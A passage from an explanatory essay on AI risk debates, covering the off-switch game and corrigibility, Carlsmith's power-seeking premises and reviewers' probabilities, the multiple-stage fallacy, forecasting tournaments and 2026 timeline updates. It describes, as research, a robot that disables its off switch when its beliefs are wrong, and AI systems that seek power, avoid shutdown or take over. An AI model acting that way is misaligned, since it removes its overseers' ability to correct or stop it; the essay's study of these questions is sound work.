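The robot now expects 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e* from waiting. This is more than the 2 it expects from acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4, which is the probability that the action is bad. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, it expects 10(*p* − *e*) from waiting and 10(2*p* − 1) from acting, so waiting is better exactly when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. In this version of the game, the robot prefers waiting to acting only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted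 at once.

### When the robot doesn't defer

In their own paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had modelled a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. They found that the robot's incentive to wait depends on how its uncertainty compares with the human's unreliability. Their critics accepted this mathematics but asked whether we could rely on the robot to have the right beliefs.

Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), argued that a programmer's error could remove the robot's incentive to leave the off switch working. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory of robots that learn what a human wants by interacting with that human.) Suppose the action in the example has a 0.6 chance of being good, but a bug makes the robot start with a belief of 0.99. The human is wrong only 2 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that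 acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.7, so it disables the switch. On the correct probabilities, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.8.

Seeing the human reach for the switch wouldn't change the robot's mind. The robot calculates a probability of 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.020, that its action is good and the human wrongly stops it, and a probability of 0.01 × 0.98, or about 0.010, that its action is bad and the human rightly stops it. So it concludes, by odds of about two to one, that the human has probably made a mistake. Carey's objection is serious because people want an off switch mainly in case they have built the machine wrongly, and here the same error that makes the switch necessary also leads the robot to disable it. Carey recommended looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the program is correct.

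Yudkowsky calls a related objection the problem of fully updated deference. The robot waits because it expects to learn something from the human's decision. Once it has learned everything it can about what the human wants, it has no reason to wait. That may not matter if it has learned correctly, since it will do what the human wants anyway. But if its initial beliefs ruled out the truth, it can end up confident and wrong, and nobody will be able to stop it.

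In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not learn what we prefer from what we do, which is the problem that *e* represents in the example, or it might not value learning at all. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility for an agent that expects to use it rationally, and the off-switch result depends on the same reasoning. An agent that makes decisions differently may turn free information down. For example, a robot that judges each option by its worst possible outcome will switch itself off rather than wait if there is any chance of human error, because waiting could end in −10. This is harmless here, but the robot hasn't deferred, because it didn't wait for the human's decision. Neth's point connects the two disputes, because if Thornley is right that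 capable machines needn't maximize expected utility, we can't assume that they will value our advice in the way the off-switch game requires.

Hadfield-Menell and Russell had never claimed that a robot should always obey. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), they worked with Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, another author of the off-switch paper, and showed that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what the human wants can do better than one that follows every order. Most people would agree that a self-driving car, for example, shouldn't stop on a motorway because a toddler has pressed a button. But Milli and colleagues found that such a robot does worse if it is mistaken about what the human cares about, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience. This is close to Carey's worry, although he wanted a safeguard that would work even if the robot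 was mistaken.

The off-switch dispute narrowed more than the coherence dispute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had stated that their guarantee holds only if the human is rational, so critics could address that condition directly. Yudkowsky and others had appealed to a family of theorems without always saying which one they meant, and Thornley's readers spent much of their time discussing what counts as a coherence theorem.

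The remaining question in the off-switch game is also easier to investigate. For ordinary tasks, developers can estimate how often people and machines are wrong. They could ask programmers to approve or reject software changes proposed by an AI system, then test which changes work. They can't easily do this for plans that are too complicated for people to judge. In those cases the human might be wrong more often than the machine, and if so, a machine that followed the theory correctly would ignore the switch.

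## Putting probabilities on the premises of AI risk arguments

In the off-switch game, the robot's choice depends on the probability that its action is bad and the probability that the human will misjudge it. Some researchers estimate probabilities without first building a game or other model. They write an argument about AI as a list of premises in ordinary English, estimate how likely each premise is, and multiply the estimates. This requires much less formal work than proving a theorem, and anyone who can read the list can take part.

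### Six premises and a product

The best-known list is by Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wanted to state the main argument for worrying about AI in a form that people could disagree about productively. He avoided relying on utility functions, so the quarrel over coherence theorems doesn't affect his argument. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070:

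1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
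4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave the premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent. Each number after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the second is the chance of strong incentives in a world where such systems are possible. The product is

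0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent.

The third and fifth premises lower the overall probability most. On the third, Carlsmith expected developers to have trouble controlling a system's objectives when they can only select for its behavior, but he thought penalizing visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humanity losing control for good. People would probably respond to damage on that scale by recalling products, passing laws or banning some systems.

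He called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. A list of premises is mainly useful for showing readers where an estimate changed, but he gave only the new total, so they can't tell which premises he had reconsidered.

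### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited people to review the report and put their own probabilities on the premises. Twelve of them made their reviews public. Their totals ranged from 0.00002 per cent (David Thorstad) to more than 77 per cent (Nate Soares of MIRI). The table compares six of the reviewers' percentages with Carlsmith's. David Wallace gave none for the sixth premise.

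| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Major damage | 5. Power lost | 6. Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
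| An anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44 per cent, not 65. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Even 44 per cent is about two million times Thorstad's total. The third and fifth premises account for a factor of about 140,000 in this gap, and the other four for a factor of only 14. So the two men mostly disagree about whether safe systems are hard to build and whether people could recover from serious failures, and hardly disagree about whether powerful AI is coming.

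The breakdown also shows where people with the same total disagree. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2 per cent, but Wallace thought it unlikely that such systems would exist by 2070 and nearly certain that badly aligned ones would do great damage, while the engineer thought the reverse.

In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, for probabilities on the same premises. Their median answers were higher than Carlsmith's on the first three premises and much lower on the last three, including 5 per cent on the fifth. Their median overall probability was 1 per cent. The six medians multiply to only 0.2 per cent, but the two figures can differ because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. Carlsmith said he had moved somewhat towards their estimates, but not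 much, and that the arguments in their reviews had hardly persuaded him.

So far, the six premises have helped show where people disagree, but they haven't settled the disagreement. They have still been useful to researchers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organizes evidence under a list of claims close to Carlsmith's, so a reader can see which premise each piece of evidence supports. As a reviewer, Thorstad complained that Carlsmith offered too little positive argument for instrumental convergence, and later wrote a paper on that weakness.

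### Does a long list make the answer too small?

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, advises against this way of estimating probabilities altogether. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50 per cent chance, which makes about 2 per cent in all. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 per cent.

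Yudkowsky's first explanation is that people don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true. Suppose you trust two experts equally. One thinks a candidate has a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, and the other thinks 10 per cent. Your chance for the first stage is the average, 50 per cent. But if the candidate passes it, the first expert is now nine times as credible as the second, so your chance for the next stage should rise to 82 per cent. Over all six stages, the right answer is the average of the experts' totals, about 27 per cent, but someone who keeps using 50 per cent will get less than 2 per cent.

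He also thinks people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. If six stages really have a 90 per cent chance each, the chance of all six is 53 per cent, but a cautious person who estimates 75 per cent for each gets 18 per cent. With enough stages, this caution can make anything look improbable, and someone who wants a low answer can list more stages. A list may also leave out other routes to the same outcome.

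Jeff Kaufman wrote one of the calculations that Yudkowsky criticized, an estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people's bodies in the hope of reviving them later) will work. He replied that each of his probabilities had assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he had considered other routes and found them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. That request is fair, because Silver's forecast is only one case, and Yudkowsky picked it after most of the surprising events had happened.

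Carlsmith had anticipated the problem. He argued that some events do require many things to go a certain way, and that a shorter list of premises can hide this. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. But the versions were bound to agree, because he had adjusted his numbers to make them consistent.

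Lifland raised a different objection to the list in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He worried that readers would estimate a lower risk from a list of steps to catastrophe than from a list of steps to safety, and Soares had a similar concern. If a good future needs six things to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance that they all do is only 26 per cent. Catastrophe then looks likely, even though readers are making the same kind of cautious, middling guesses that made it look unlikely before.

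*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a matching trap for people who list many ways for something to happen. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 3 per cent chance. The chance of at least one occurring is about 26 per cent, but someone unwilling to assign any route less than 10 per cent will get about 65 per cent.

Everyone in this exchange accepts the multiplication rule, but they disagree about which stages to list and whether people can estimate conditional probabilities well. Researchers could test this by choosing events that will be over within a year, giving some forecasters a list of three stages and others a list of twelve for the same event, and comparing the accuracy of their overall probabilities.

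### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, has twice tested whether people agree more after discussing the premises with each other at length. In the first test, a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

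Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't had time to understand the arguments about AI, so the institute organized an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly through referrals from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued on a forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

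They were forecasting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed tiny. This definition differed from the one in Carlsmith's report, and it excluded a future in which billions of people lived comfortably under the control of machines.

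| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another now thought that AI was more likely to take over without wiping people out. Only one gave a reason that might have come from an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. The sixth gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who had made a typing error.

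Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so the two sides don't seem to have misunderstood each other. They also disagreed about more than whether a few people might survive in remote places. Their median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity in any five-year period before 2100 were still 32 per cent and 1 per cent.

### Why the cruxes were so weak

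The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

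Part of the reason is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's probability today is the average of the probabilities they would hold after learning each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If two people assign the same probabilities to the answers, they shouldn't expect learning the answer to bring them closer. Some answers may narrow the gap between them, but others will widen it by at least as much on average.

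We can expect a crux to help only if the two sides also disagree about what the answer will be. Suppose a worried person thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that METR will find the dangerous abilities, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 24 per cent if it does and 4 per cent if it doesn't, which averages to 20 per cent. A sceptic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that METR will find them, and puts the risk at 1 per cent if it does and zero if it doesn't, which averages to 0.1 per cent. If METR finds nothing, the worried person is surprised and lowers their estimate to 4 per cent, so the gap shrinks from about 20 points to 4. If METR finds the abilities, the gap grows to 23 points. But in the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the near future and still disagreed about extinction, so questions about the near future were unlikely to surprise only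 one side.

The two groups were also unsure about different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Evidence that mattered a great deal to one group might therefore not change the other's views.

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed less over longer periods. The median probability that AI could outdo humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned group. For a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as a halving of the population, the sceptics gave a probability of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. The groups differed most on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned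 participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

This disagreement reflected a difference in what the two groups counted as evidence. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were much use for forecasting. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. This difference makes the dispute hard to settle with numbered premises, because a sceptic who distrusts long arguments about the future won't trust one more when its steps are numbered.

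Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that the concerned group needed long arguments because they were predicting a break with history, whereas a sceptic could simply point out that nothing like it had happened before. Another thought an argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to sway people chosen for their good predictions. A third asked whether the concerned participants trusted such arguments in general or only about AI. Researchers could answer that by checking whether people who trust many-step arguments do better or worse at ordinary forecasts.

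The study was small, and the organizers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the percentages don't represent any wider group. But if explaining the arguments more fully were enough to make informed people agree, the percentages should have changed more than they did.

Other adversarial collaborations have done somewhat better. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of them, mostly in psychology. About 34 per cent said that they had changed their views, 24 per cent said that they hadn't, and for 41 per cent the answer was more complicated. One said that people rarely change their minds and "just open them a little wider." The true rate of persuasion is probably lower. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. (Philip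 Tetlock, who also worked on both of the institute's studies, has long promoted the method.)

Most of these scholars had an advantage over the people arguing about AI because they could run an experiment together. One reported discovering that a choice in their own team's analysis had partly caused the conflicting results. No eight-week experiment can show whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

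### Argument maps and safety cases

Another approach is to draw the argument as a map, in which each claim has its own box and arrows run from premises to the conclusions they support. A critic can then point to a weak box or arrow. Scott Alexander argues against this in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*. He often gets grant applications for such projects and always turns them down. His example is the claim that lockdowns hurt the economy during the COVID pandemic. Even if everyone accepts it, they can't tell whether a lockdown was a bad idea until someone has estimated the harms and benefits and decided how to compare them. Someone else may object to lockdowns because of civil rights, however the harms and benefits compare. Adding more boxes makes the map harder to use, and the map still shows the conclusion as something that either follows or doesn't, when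 it should have a probability.

Alexander also thinks that arguments rarely depend on a false fact or a named fallacy. He once took part in a panel on why people disagree about AI risk, and the closest it came to an answer was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others expect things to change slowly. The institute found nearly the same thing, and neither side has made a mistake that a map could expose. He also objects that few people would use such a tool, because few go online hoping for a more careful argument.

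Carlsmith's list avoids one of these problems because it gives every premise a probability. At their best, maps can show two people that they agree on a conclusion for opposite reasons, as the reviewers' table does. Sorting premises by type can also help. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, separates them into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Carlsmith's first premise is factual and his sixth is partly moral, so data about AI systems could not settle both. The best evidence for maps comes from teaching. The philosopher Tim van Gelder found that students who practised with them for a term became noticeably better at analysing arguments, but those students were not trying to settle a dispute with an opponent.

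Engineers have more experience with structured arguments than anyone in these debates. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, they often have to write a safety case, a document that argues, from evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Some computer scientists have proposed writing these arguments in formal logic so that software can check them. Patrick Graydon, a researcher at NASA, surveyed the proposals in 2015 and concluded that it wasn't clear whether formal logic would improve safety cases or be worth the cost. He suggested experiments to find out.

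Suppose engineers argue in a safety case that a train's brakes are safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list. A program could detect that the argument also needs the premise that the list is complete. It could also easily recheck the whole argument after each design change, which is tedious for people. But it couldn't discover that the list leaves out ice on the rails. A driver or a mechanic might notice the omission if they could read the document. Graydon warned that formal logic could shut out such readers, much as equations seem to put off many biologists.

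### What did change forecasts

During these debates, several well-known forecasters changed their estimates of when AI would reach certain abilities, and they usually cited measurements. One of the most common comes from METR, which gives AI systems tasks and records how long each would take a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025, with a horizon of perhaps eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that this hadn't happened. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210, but there had been no very large jump.

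The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario about a rapid takeoff, revises its forecasts several times a year. Its members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of Carlsmith's reviewers. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the group had become unhappy with its own method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that nobody knew what time horizon would be long enough to replace programmers. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend would speed up, and the forecasts depended heavily on the answer. The group therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers' work, which people might be able to measure. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, and the extra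 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast after six months and three times as fast after a year.

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress in AI about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given a 50 per cent chance of its arriving before 2029. METR's estimate is rough, since it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Still, these forecasters changed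 their views more in response to this one estimate than the institute's participants had after eight weeks of argument.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to the same report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could be in a position to take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also lists many people who remain sceptical.

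These forecasters already took AI risk seriously, so they may have been more willing than most to believe the report. The record of past forecasts gives the sceptics more reason to reconsider. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

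The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, but that doesn't mean they were wrong about the risk of catastrophe, since they already thought very capable AI would probably exist by 2100. However, their low forecasts of catastrophe rested partly on the assumption that the world changes slowly, which has led to poor predictions about AI.

Carlsmith's list helps to work out how much the new evidence should matter to each person. If the evidence made the first premise certain and didn't change the probabilities of the others, Carlsmith's original total would rise from 5 to 8 per cent and Lifland's from 30 to 46. Wallace's would rise from 2 to 17 per cent, because he had mainly doubted that the systems would exist. The anonymous engineer's would hardly change, from about 2.3 to 2.5 per cent. In practice the other probabilities would probably change too. If these systems arrive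 in 2027 instead of 2060, researchers will have had much less time to make them safe, but we will know much more about how they work than anyone did in 2021.

Most of the institute's questions will have answers by 2030. The sceptics said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous abilities more seriously than theory, so the METR crux is a fair test of whether evidence can change their minds. The concerned participants also agreed to a test, and they should worry less if years go by and nobody finds those abilities.
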